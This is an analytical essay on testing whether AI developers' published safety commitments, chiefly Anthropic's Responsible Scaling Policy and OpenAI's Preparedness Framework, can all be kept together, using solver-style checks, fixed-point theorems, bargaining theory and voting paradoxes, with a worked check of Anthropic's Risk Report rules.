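A solver can take the deadline, the disclosure promise and the procedure almost as written, because they concern dates and definite acts. Someone still has to decide whether "every 3-6 months" forbids a report after two months or only sets a maximum gap of six months.

Vague wording causes less trouble in a trigger than in a duty. People may disagree about whether a model has reached OpenAI's first threshold, High capability. But the full test from the section on conditional duties covers both possibilities, so the solver can represent "High" as a yes-or-no variable without a definition.

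"Sufficiently minimized" is harder to check. If the solver treats it as another free variable, it can set it to "yes" and report that OpenAI can deploy the model. It would then miss a conflict with, say, a promised launch date. To find the conflict, someone would have to specify which safeguards are sufficient and how long they take to build.

Confidentiality promises have a similar problem. Anthropic's examples of confidential information include intellectual property, national security matters, and a model's architecture, cost and size. Reviewers may be unable to publish a full critique without revealing some of this, depending on what they need to discuss.

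If Anthropic expects to lead the industry and doesn't, it has made a wrong prediction but hasn't necessarily broken a promise. Zhu ranks the strength of promises by their verbs, with "must" and "will" the strongest, followed by "aim" and "expect", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". A joint check could treat the first group as strict and give the second group weights, as a MaxSAT solver allows. Treating every aspiration in the second group as strict might produce conflicts between things the company never promised.

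### A threshold with a number in it

A threshold can include a number and still be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation.

Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' worth of progress in one year. If progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 each year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81, rather than by 18.

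The threshold in version 3.0 could mean either a doubled pace of progress or doubled productivity among researchers. Version 3.1 specified the pace of progress. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if automation sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much, because the overall pace would not have risen.

Applying the revised definition was still difficult. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR examined the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

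On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In a report dated 9 November, it had stated, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about the company's overall progress and the report is about a single model.

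The difference matters for a joint check because some of Anthropic's other duties apply only to a "highly capable" *model*, which Anthropic defines as one it concludes has crossed this threshold. If the company has crossed it because of its overall pace of progress, the policy doesn't make clear which models, if any, are highly capable. Someone checking the policy should therefore test it under both readings.

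### Discretion clauses

A discretion clause lets the developer decide whether or how a commitment applies. Some of these clauses cover what triggers the commitment. Anthropic considers its research threshold met "if we determine" that one of its two conditions holds. Others cover what the developer must do. Zhu found that OpenAI once promised to continue enabling outside researchers and governments to access its models, but that version 2 of its framework has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. Under a footnote in the same version, models derived from one below the High threshold will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures.

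A solver can fail to detect a conflict between promises when the developer decides whether the condition for one of them has been met. For example, a developer might promise to pause if it determines that a model is dangerous, and also promise customers that it won't pause. If the solver treats that determination as the developer's choice, it can satisfy both promises by having the developer never determine that a model is dangerous.

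The solver should instead treat the determination as part of the situation. One can also run the check with and without the discretion clauses. A conflict that appears only without them shows how the developer would have to use its discretion to keep its promises.

Developers have reasons to want discretion. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes a review of its first year under the original policy. It had completed one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and says the delay allowed better testing. Because the deadline was precise, the failure was easy to detect. Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and responded by extending the interval to six months.

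### How version 3 moved Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, under the earlier versions Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

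Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its current successor keeps the same structure:

| Material | Anthropic's description | Place in a joint check |
|---|---|---|
| Company plans | what it expects to achieve "regardless of what any other company does" | a commitment, if the wording is firm enough |
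| Recommendations for the industry | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | none |
| Goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap | "not hard commitments but rather public goals" | at most a weighted preference |

(The policy also includes a few promises that depend on what competitors do.)

Anthropic could carry out its whole plan for automated research and still fall short of its own recommendation. It recommends that a developer at the automated research threshold make a strong case that even state-backed attackers and malicious insiders, including the chief executive, couldn't use the developer's models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security projects, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, test its models' alignment and safeguards, and report on the results.

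Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days but adopted one of 14, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise wholly inadequate. The promise is more definite than most, but to check it, someone would have to decide which models "advance the frontier" and when training ends.

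A public goal with a date and a test can be easier to check than a binding promise, because many binding promises lack these. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme by 1 January 2027, and had "moderate confidence" of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties run between April and September.

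Zhu traced what happened to each commitment when version 3.0 replaced version 2.2. Of the 69 commitments in the older text, Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56, strengthened four, and left nine materially unchanged. A relocated commitment now appears only as a recommendation or in a companion document. Anthropic also added 26 new commitments.

### Reasons and replies

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite:

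- Capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes the highest of its security levels as "currently not possible".

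Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that doing so would have defeated the policy's purpose.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's openness about the change but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, which makes future trust and coordination harder. In a follow-up post, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He also argues that Anthropic should try very hard to do at least what it recommends for everyone else.

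The old policy's central commitment was not contradictory, since Anthropic could always have kept it by pausing. The difficulty arises when we add one of the company's aims. In the current policy, Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on, it could lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument amounts to a conflict among three statements:

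1. Anthropic won't train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.
2. Anthropic will stay at the frontier.
3. No company can provide the strictest safeguards alone.

Any two of these statements can be true together, but the three can't all be true if staying at the frontier requires models that need the strictest safeguards and Anthropic gets no outside help. Version 3 removes the conflict by turning much of the first statement into a recommendation. Giving up the second statement would also remove it, as would government help that made the third false.

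### What researchers have measured

Four studies have examined AI developers' promises systematically, but none tested whether a developer could keep all of its promises together.

| Study | Material | Question |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 12 safety frameworks | Which common elements does each one contain? |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks | How well does each one meet 65 criteria for managing risk? |
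| Zhu | 12 pairs of successive versions, from 7 developers | Which commitments changed, and did the developer disclose it? |
| Wang and colleagues | public evidence on 16 companies | Did each company keep its White House pledges? |

METR looked for nine elements in twelve frameworks. All twelve included safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a process for updates. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. These counts show how many frameworks cover each topic, but not whether the promises on different topics are compatible. The counts date from December 2025, so they cover Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0, both since replaced.

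Stelling and colleagues graded the quality of frameworks and Wang and colleagues scored companies' conduct, but neither set of scores shows whether a company's promises are compatible.

Zhu compared 710 commitments across versions and checked whether each developer's account of a revision identified the changes. About 64% of material changes were "silent" in a strict sense, meaning that a reader of the account couldn't tell that a particular commitment had changed in a particular direction. In about half of these cases, the account did mention the kind of commitment involved. If those cases aren't counted as silent, the figure falls to 30%.

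Developers weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 75% of the commitments that they changed rather than added. They were also less open about these changes, 70% of which were silent in the strict sense, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment. DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1 was an exception, strengthening ten commitments and weakening six.

Language models did much of the coding in this study, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes independently. The models agreed well on which changes were material, but less well on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part. The rate of silent changes is therefore less certain than the overall direction of change.

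Adding or strengthening a commitment can create a conflict, but weakening one can't. In the revisions that Zhu traced, developers added 173 commitments, which need a new check for conflicts. So do 54 changes recorded as weakenings, because each loosened a commitment in one respect and tightened it in another.

Recording exactly which file a check used is also important. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer changed a framework's text but kept the same web address or version label, and two of these changes were material.

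## Can promises that depend on competitors contradict one another?

Promises that depend on competitors can contradict one another, even if each developer could keep all of its own. The published clauses discussed here don't contradict one another if every developer adopts them, but with slightly different wording they would.

A competitor-contingent commitment is a promise whose content depends on what other developers do. To test several together, we treat all the developers' choices as a single plan, such as "A pauses while B and C carry on." Each plan then either keeps or breaks each promise.

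### What developers have published

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has three such commitments. In the version now in force, they amount to:

| Clause | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| In the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or imminently will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | to require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
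| Strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make such an argument | to meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | to make a significant effort to meet or exceed it, though not necessarily to delay |

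Neither of the clauses about delay applies if even one competitor has a highly capable model and can't show that it is safe, because Anthropic is then not in the lead and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures. Yet this is the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite its policy. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the clauses don't cover, but it could consider pausing and still carry on.

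Both clauses about delay also depend on the term "highly capable", and therefore on the automated research threshold that Anthropic declared met in its November filing. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models behind that decision or give their arrival dates. Those dates matter because the "in the lead" clause covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop". Anthropic says in the filing only that it is still evaluating the implications.

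OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company reduce its safeguard requirements in a capability area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. It was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced its first model with Critical capability in cybersecurity.

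Google DeepMind has used looser wording. In version 2 of its framework, from February 2025, it warned that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also had an escape clause before version 3. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that the company could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, also says that earlier versions warned that the company might remove key commitments if others didn't adhere to similar ones. Mowshowitz sees the main change in version 3 as Anthropic no longer promising to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first.

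### If every developer adopted the same clause

At most one developer can really be in the lead, so the "in the lead" clause would bind one developer at a time. If the leader delays and a competitor catches up, the leader's duty to delay ends. The delay may therefore last no longer than the leader's head start, but the clause never requires developers to do incompatible things.

All developers can also "meet or exceed" one another's protections by matching whoever has the best ones. A developer that can't do so yet can keep the promise by delaying until it can. Without the word "meet", the promises would contradict one another. If A and B each promised to be strictly safer than every competitor, A would have to be safer than B and B safer than A. A pairwise check would find this contradiction because it involves only two developers.

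General upleveling would spread affordable improvements until no company had a significantly better safeguard that others could match at similar cost. It resembles what Amodei calls a Race to the Top, in which one company's responsible practices pressure others to adopt them. He thinks this works best when the leading company sets the example.

OpenAI's clause requires a developer that lowers its safeguards to be strictly safer than another developer. If all developers adopt the clause, start from the same level, and measure safeguards on the same scale, none of them can lower theirs. If any did, the one with the weakest safeguards would break the clause, because no competitor would have weaker ones.

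This protection disappears if developers start from different levels. In a constructed example with a scale from 0 to 10, A has promised level 10 and B has only ever promised level 6. Provided that overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase, A can treat B's safeguards as not comparable and drop to 7, and both developers will have kept their promises.

Another problem arises when companies measure protection on different scales. If A has better security and B has better monitoring, each might honestly judge itself more protective than the other. Both could then lower their safeguards and believe they had kept the clause, although no shared scale would rank each above the other. OpenAI's clause also requires it to share information that validates its claim, which should at least reveal such a disagreement.

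### Promises that rise together

Suppose each developer chooses a safety level from 0 to 10 and promises to set it based on the other developers' levels. If no promise requires a developer to lower its level when others raise theirs, the developers can keep all their promises at once. This follows from the Knaster–Tarski fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a fixed point, here a combination of levels that no developer has to change.

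In a constructed example, A promises to match the higher of B and C, B promises to match A but never go below 3, and C promises to match B. We start with everyone at 0 and repeatedly update all three levels:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

This always works. No level can fall in round 1, because everyone starts at the bottom. If no level fell in one round, none can fall in the next, because each developer is responding to levels at least as high as before. Three developers can climb at most 30 steps in total, so the process has to stop, and when it stops every promise is kept.

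The process also finds the lowest solution, because it never raises anyone above their level in any other solution. Starting with everyone at 10 and working down would find the highest. In the example, nobody has to move from 10, and any common level from 3 to 10 satisfies all three promises.

The theorem also covers scales with infinitely many levels, as long as every collection of levels has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound on the scale. Promises don't have to change smoothly, so a developer's level can jump when a competitor passes some threshold. (If every promise sets only a minimum, a simpler argument is enough, because everyone can go to the top of the scale.)

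The theorem doesn't cover a promise to strictly exceed a competitor, because the scale ends at 10 and a developer whose competitor is at 10 would have to be at 11. Removing the upper limit doesn't help, since two developers who both made this promise would keep overtaking each other forever.

A promise to relax when competitors are lax fits the theorem, because the required level still rises and falls with theirs. The danger is that the solution may be at a low level. The theorem doesn't cover promises that move in the opposite direction from competitors, such as a promise to do less because a competitor is doing more.

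Promises that conflict when developers have only two options may be compatible if developers can choose levels in between. For example, A promises to match B, B promises to match C, and C promises to set its level at 10 minus A's. These promises conflict if the only options are 0 and 10, but all three developers can settle at 5 if they can choose any level in that range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution whenever levels can take any value in such a range and each promised level varies continuously with the other developers' levels.

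### A loop of pauses

Promises about pausing can conflict in the same way. In a constructed example, A promises to pause if and only if B does, B if and only if C does, and C if and only if A does not. C might make such a promise because it wants either itself or A, but not both, to stay at the frontier.

| Plan | A does the same as B | B does the same as C | C does the opposite of A |
|---|---|---|---|
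| All three pause | kept | kept | broken |
| Only A and B pause | kept | broken | kept |
| Only B and C pause | broken | kept | kept |

For each pair of promises, one of these plans satisfies both, but no plan satisfies all three, because the promises form a parity loop with a single switch, like the impossible ring of data centres.

A lawyer at any one of these companies would probably find nothing wrong with its promise, because each developer can always keep its word once the other two have chosen. But if A changes its choice to match B, C has to change too, and then so does B.

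"Exactly if" also combines two promises. A has promised to pause if B does, and *not* to pause if B doesn't. Developers have much less reason to make the second kind of promise. Suppose they make only the first kind, so that A will pause if B does, B will pause if C does, and C will pause if A doesn't. All three can then pause without breaking a promise. Dropping any one of the six one-way promises is enough to remove the conflict.

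Reaction times can remove the contradiction but leave developers pausing and resuming in an endless cycle. Suppose each developer responds one day later and nobody is pausing at first. C pauses on day 1, B on day 2 and A on day 3. C then resumes on day 4, B on day 5 and A on day 6, and the cycle starts again. Each developer keeps its promises throughout and is paused half the time.

### When nobody has to pause

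Promises that depend on competitors can sometimes all be kept in more than one way, which is a different problem from being impossible to keep together. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in an essay quoted by Lawfare that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. Suppose that three developers each promise to pause if and only if both of the others do. All three promises are kept in just two cases, when everyone pauses and when nobody does.

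Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, calls Anthropic's statement "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that at least one competitor will never pause. The objection is fair if everyone waits for the others to pause. If nobody has paused at the start, the updating process from the Knaster–Tarski example stops immediately at the solution in which nobody pauses. But the promise isn't empty, because it would rule out carrying on if the others did stop.

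A letter reported by Fortune (2026) in July asked for ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A common starting date would help developers reach the solution in which everyone pauses, because no developer would have to pause first.

One unconditional pause can lead every developer to pause if the others' thresholds are low enough to be met in turn. Suppose A pauses whatever happens, B pauses if at least one other developer does, and C pauses if at least two others do. B then follows A, and C follows both. But if A also waits for one other developer to pause, nobody has to pause.

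The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the same effect in crowds in 1978. In his example, one person in a crowd of 100 will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on, so all 100 end up rioting. If the person who would have joined one rioter waits for two instead, only the first person riots.

The voluntary steps Amodei announced in November don't depend on competitors. They could start a chain of this kind only if other developers responded, and a conditional promise would make that response more predictable.

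Developers also need evidence about their competitors' actions. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough to tell whether its clauses apply. Even outside reviewers with unusual access may be unable to publish everything they learn. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report but kept the right to redact non-public information from the published review. Competitors would presumably see less than METR did. If no developer has strong evidence about its competitors, clauses that require such evidence never apply.

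Mengesha proposes that AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies submit their if-then plans for a set of scenarios to a registry run by a public authority. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps. Mengesha is concerned with coordination in a crisis, but the same plans could be tested for loops. A developer can't find a loop by checking only its own promises, because A's promise refers only to B, not to C.

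### Lessons from bargaining

Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that negotiators can gain by making it hard for themselves to back down, since the other side must then give way or go without a deal. If both sides do this and their demands are incompatible, both may refuse to give way. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model of this, two bargainers decide whether to commit before they know how hard it will be to back down. Each may reasonably take the risk, but if backing down turns out to be hard for both, they reach no agreement even though both would have preferred one.

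Incompatible demands are easy to see when there are only two bargainers, but with three, the demands can pass a pairwise check and still conflict. For example, if three developers share a power supply and each commits to taking 40% of it, their commitments add up to 120% of the supply, even though any two add up to only 80%.

In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet showed how to avoid circular promises. In their model, a commitment depends on the other player's *commitment* rather than their action. Each player chooses a commitment from a list, and each commitment specifies what to do for every commitment the other player might choose. The two chosen commitments together determine what both players do.

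In a constructed example, two developers each choose whether to sign a reciprocal pledge. A developer that signs will pause if the other has signed too, and carry on otherwise. A developer that doesn't sign will carry on regardless.

| | B signs | B declines |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | both pause | both carry on |
| A declines | both carry on | both carry on |

Suppose each developer would most like to carry on while the other pauses, but prefers both pausing to both carrying on. If both have signed the reciprocal pledge, both must pause, and neither gains by withdrawing, because the other would then carry on too. If each had instead promised only to pause when the other pauses, both could keep that promise by never pausing.

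Signing is still voluntary, and neither side gains by signing alone. More generally, Kalai and colleagues proved that in a two-player game, conditional commitments can support any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as it could secure for itself. That range includes bad outcomes as well as good ones.

This approach doesn't make the loop of pauses consistent. C could no longer promise to do the opposite of whatever A *does*. It would have to specify an action for each combination of pledges that A and B might sign, and A and B would have to do the same. Every combination would then lead to an outcome, but no outcome could satisfy all three original promises.

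The model also assumes that players can see each other's commitments and can't withdraw their own. Anthropic can revise its policy with its board's approval, so a competitor would take a risk by relying on it.

### Rules adopted by vote

Developers could replace their separate promises with common rules, but voting on the rules one at a time can produce a contradiction that none of the voters supported. In a constructed example, three developers set up an association and vote on three rules:

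- Members share everything they learn about jailbreaks with all other members.
- Any AI developer may join.
- Nobody shares information about jailbreaks with a developer whose security is weak.

A member has learned something about jailbreaks, and a developer with weak security wants to join. Given these facts, the association could follow any two of the rules, but not all three.

| Voter | Share with all members | Open membership | No sharing if security is weak |
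|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | no | yes |
| C | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

The association has adopted three incompatible rules, even though each developer voted for two compatible ones. A company's board could also adopt incompatible commitments by voting on a safety framework clause by clause.

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, and separately Franz Dietrich and Christian List, worked out when this can happen. Suppose an odd number of people, at least three, vote yes or no on each proposal, and each person's votes are consistent with one another. The majority's decisions are then certain to be consistent if and only if no minimal conflict has more than two members. A "no" counts as support for the opposite of a proposal, so a conflict can include rejections as well as approvals.

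If the majority's decisions conflict and no minimal conflict has more than two members, the decisions must include two that contradict each other or one that is impossible by itself. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so somebody voted for both contradictory decisions or for the impossible one. That can't happen if everyone's votes are consistent.

For the other half, suppose a minimal conflict of three or more decisions is divided into three groups. Each of three voters supports a different pair of groups and rejects at least one decision in the remaining group. Each voter's votes can be consistent, because removing any decision from a minimal conflict leaves a consistent set. But every decision gets at least two of the three votes, so the majority adopts them all. A similar division works with more voters.

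Votes on minimum and maximum values for independent quantities are therefore safe. For other proposals, safety can be hard to determine. Ulle Endriss, Umberto Grandi and Daniele Porello proved in 2012 that checking whether a list of proposals meets the condition is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The check must show that, however people vote, every inconsistent group of decisions contains either one decision that is inconsistent by itself or two that conflict. After the vote, testing whether the rules that passed are consistent takes only one solver query.

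Requiring a larger majority to adopt a rule can also prevent contradictions. Suppose a rule needs more than two thirds of the votes and a rejected rule has no effect. If three rules conflict, each consistent voter opposes at least one of them, so at least one rule has a third or more of the voters against it and fails. Preventing a conflict among k rules requires a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, which is more than 90% for ten rules. Unanimity prevents conflicts of any size, but it also lets one developer block any rule.

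Another option is to vote on complete sets of rules, since nobody with consistent views would support an impossible set. But the vote may not produce a winner. With three sets, one majority may prefer the first to the second, another the second to the third, and another the third to the first.

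## How would a joint check of one developer's commitments run?

A joint check takes eight steps:

1. Fix the versions of the documents and the date.
2. List the commitments, with the trigger for each.
3. Agree on what shared terms mean.
4. Write down the background facts.
5. List the situations that could arise.
6. Test the whole set in each situation.
7. Reduce every failure to its minimal conflicts.
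8. Have a person compare each conflict with the original text.

Anthropic's rules for its Risk Reports, in sections 3.1 to 3.6 of version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, are short enough to check by hand. In these reports, Anthropic describes the dangers of its models and explains why it is going ahead with them. Even Mowshowitz, who sees version 3 as a plan rather than a set of commitments, counts the reports among the parts that seem to matter most.

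The encoding below is an illustration and its situations are hypothetical, so a clash in it is not a finding about Anthropic's conduct.

### Fixing the text and the date

The check uses version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic changed the policy four times between its February and August reports, and the August *Risk Report* (2026) has five headings about the changes.

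Even a small revision can change the result. Suppose a law allows only 250 of Anthropic's employees to see part of a report, and Anthropic has more staff than that. Version 3.3 required Anthropic to share the unredacted report with all staff who have regular clearance, so Anthropic would have to break either the promise or the law. Version 3.4 requires sharing it with at least 200 employees, so Anthropic could comply with both.

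The date of the check also matters, because facts change while the text of the commitments stays the same. Zinner recounts that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research, then declared on 10 November that it had met it. A check dated 9 November would therefore start from a different fact than one dated a day later.

### Listing the commitments

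The main commitments in these sections are:

| | When it applies | What Anthropic promises | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | always | to publish a Risk Report every 3–6 months | 3.1 |
| R2 | each report | to describe its models and actions as of a "coverage date" at most 30 days before publication | 3.1 |
| R3 | Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly | to publish an analysis of that model within 30 days | 3.1 |
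| R4 | each report | to include its evidence and anything else material to the risk analysis | 3.3 |
| R5 | each redaction in the public version | to disclose that the redaction exists | 3.5 |
| R6 | the report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review | to hold an external review | 3.6 |
| R7 | each external review | to choose experts who have reason to be candid and no conflict of interest, with the Trust's approval | 3.6.1 |
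| R8 | each external review | to send reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the Board and the Trust | 3.6.2 |
| R9 | each external review | to show every section to at least one reviewer, withholding only what the law or Anthropic's legal rights require | 3.6.2 |
| R10 | each external review | to let reviewers publish anything except confidential information | 3.6.3 |

The check also needs Anthropic's duty to obey the law on sharing information.

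Some sentences in these sections don't belong in the table because they aren't commitments. Anthropic "will work toward a practice of" comprehensive public review, which is an aspiration, and R6 is the minimum Anthropic promises in the meantime. Section 3.5 permits Anthropic to redact the public version for reasons including legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy.

### Agreeing on terms

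Two documents may use the same phrase differently. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while Anthropic addresses legal definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, in separate documents. A check that covers both kinds of document should therefore give the phrase a separate variable for each meaning, or it may find a conflict between duties that concern different things.

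Careful people may also encode the same sentence differently. Anthropic's first policy named some placeholder tasks for testing how well models work autonomously. Anthropic later replaced those tests without changing the policy. It then acknowledged that the text was ambiguous and could be read as requiring a policy update too, in which case Anthropic hadn't followed its own policy.

Publishing and testing every serious reading of the policy is a reasonable response to critics who might conclude that the result of a formal check depends mainly on who does the encoding. Ten clauses with two readings each give 1,024 versions of the policy, but a solver doesn't have to check them separately. It can treat the choice of readings as part of the situation and search for a combination that produces a conflict. If a conflict appears under every reading, choosing a different reading won't resolve it.

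The term "highly capable" needs this treatment because the policy doesn't make clear whether Anthropic's November declaration makes any particular model highly capable. The threshold is also open to dispute. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's reviewers called a crossing by July only plausible, while their colleague Ajeya Cotra later wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Anthropic may clear this up, since its co-founder Sam McCandlish has promised an analysis of where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

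Until then, a checker can test both readings. If Anthropic's overall progress is enough for its models to count as highly capable, it must get an external review of its next report when the public version is significantly redacted. If each model has to cross the threshold itself, Anthropic may not need that review.

### Background facts and situations

A review can happen only if at least one independent expert is willing to do it, the Trust approves that person, and the reviewer finishes the work. Anthropic controls none of these conditions, so whoever runs the check has to assume they hold.

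The facts for a joint check also include the developer's agreements with reviewers. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier need approval to publish. Those in the second and third don't, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge publicly. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

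These terms don't conflict with R10 when Anthropic arranges a review voluntarily. But if R6 requires the review, a right to block publication for any reason would conflict with R10, and Anthropic would have to change the terms or use someone else.

For the external review, five questions separate the situations:

- Does the report cover a highly capable model?
- Does the public version omit so much that it counts as significantly redacted?
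- Has the Trust asked for a review of the whole report?
- Does a law limit who may see part of the report?
- If so, is any suitable reviewer both independent and legally allowed to see that part?

The first three questions have eight combinations of answers. The last two have three, because the fifth question matters only if the answer to the fourth is yes. Multiplying these gives 24 situations, and Anthropic has to hold a review in 15 of them.

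### Testing the rules as written

One plan keeps all the commitments in all 24 situations. Anthropic publishes the report with whatever redactions the law requires, and discloses each one. If it has to hold a review, it chooses an independent expert and withholds only what the law forbids that person to see. The dates also work:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | coverage date |
| 20 | the Board, the Trust and the reviewers receive the report |
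| 30 | Anthropic publishes the report |
| 50 | the reviewers publish their comments |

These sections don't require Anthropic to wait for the reviewers before publishing. If the previous report came out three to six months before day 30, the plan also satisfies R1.

Several exceptions and qualifications make this possible:

| Exception or qualification | Problem without it |
|---|---|
| A report can stop at a coverage date up to 30 days before publication | A model released the day before publication would need a full analysis overnight |
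| R3 calls for a separate analysis, not a new Risk Report | If "3–6 months" sets a minimum gap, a dangerous model found in the first month would require a report too early |
| Anthropic can redact the public version | R4 could require it to publish evidence that the law keeps secret |
| Reasons for redactions can be "very high-level" | Explaining a redaction might reveal what it hides |
| Different reviewers can take different sections | Anthropic would need one reviewer with expertise in every subject |
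| Reviewers don't have to see what the law forbids them to see | Full access could conflict with the law and with independence |

The fourth problem has already come up in practice. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing sensitive information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

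### Removing the legal exception

The last exception in the table is half a sentence in section 3.6.2. If we deleted it, R9 would require Anthropic to show every section to a reviewer, regardless of the law.

Now suppose that a report includes classified test results that matter to the overall risk. The law allows only people with a security clearance to see them, and every outside expert with a clearance has a financial interest in Anthropic. (The independence rule also covers everyone above a reviewer in the reporting chain, so a manager's shares would be enough to disqualify someone.) Anthropic must hold a review and is going ahead with it. It has three options:

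| Plan | Full access | Legal compliance | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the results to an independent reviewer without a clearance | kept | broken | kept |
| Show them to a cleared reviewer who owns Anthropic shares | kept | kept | broken |
| Withhold them from an independent reviewer | broken | kept | kept |

Anthropic can keep any two of these commitments but not all three, so a pairwise check would miss the conflict. Splitting the report among reviewers doesn't help, because no suitable reviewer can take the classified section. The commitments conflict in five of the 24 situations, those in which Anthropic must hold a review, the law limits access, and no cleared reviewer is independent. With the exception restored, the third plan violates none of the commitments.

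If we treat the law as a background fact, the first plan is no longer available, and the conflict is between just two commitments, full access and independence. A pairwise check would find that conflict.

In the table, we assume that the report contains the test results and that the review goes ahead, but these are also promises (R4 and R6). If we add them to the set under test, Anthropic could also avoid the conflict by leaving the results out of the report or skipping the review. The minimal conflict then involves five promises, and even a check of every group of four would miss it.

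### Confirming a conflict against the text

An encoder who overlooked the exception in section 3.6.2 would get the same three-way conflict from the real policy. A person who checked that conflict against the policy's text should notice that the exception was left out and reject the conflict.

The reviewer should also ask whether the situation could arise. For example, a government employee might have a clearance and no stake in Anthropic, or Anthropic might be able to arrange a clearance for an independent expert before the report is due. Even if the situation is unlikely, keeping the exception has little downside.

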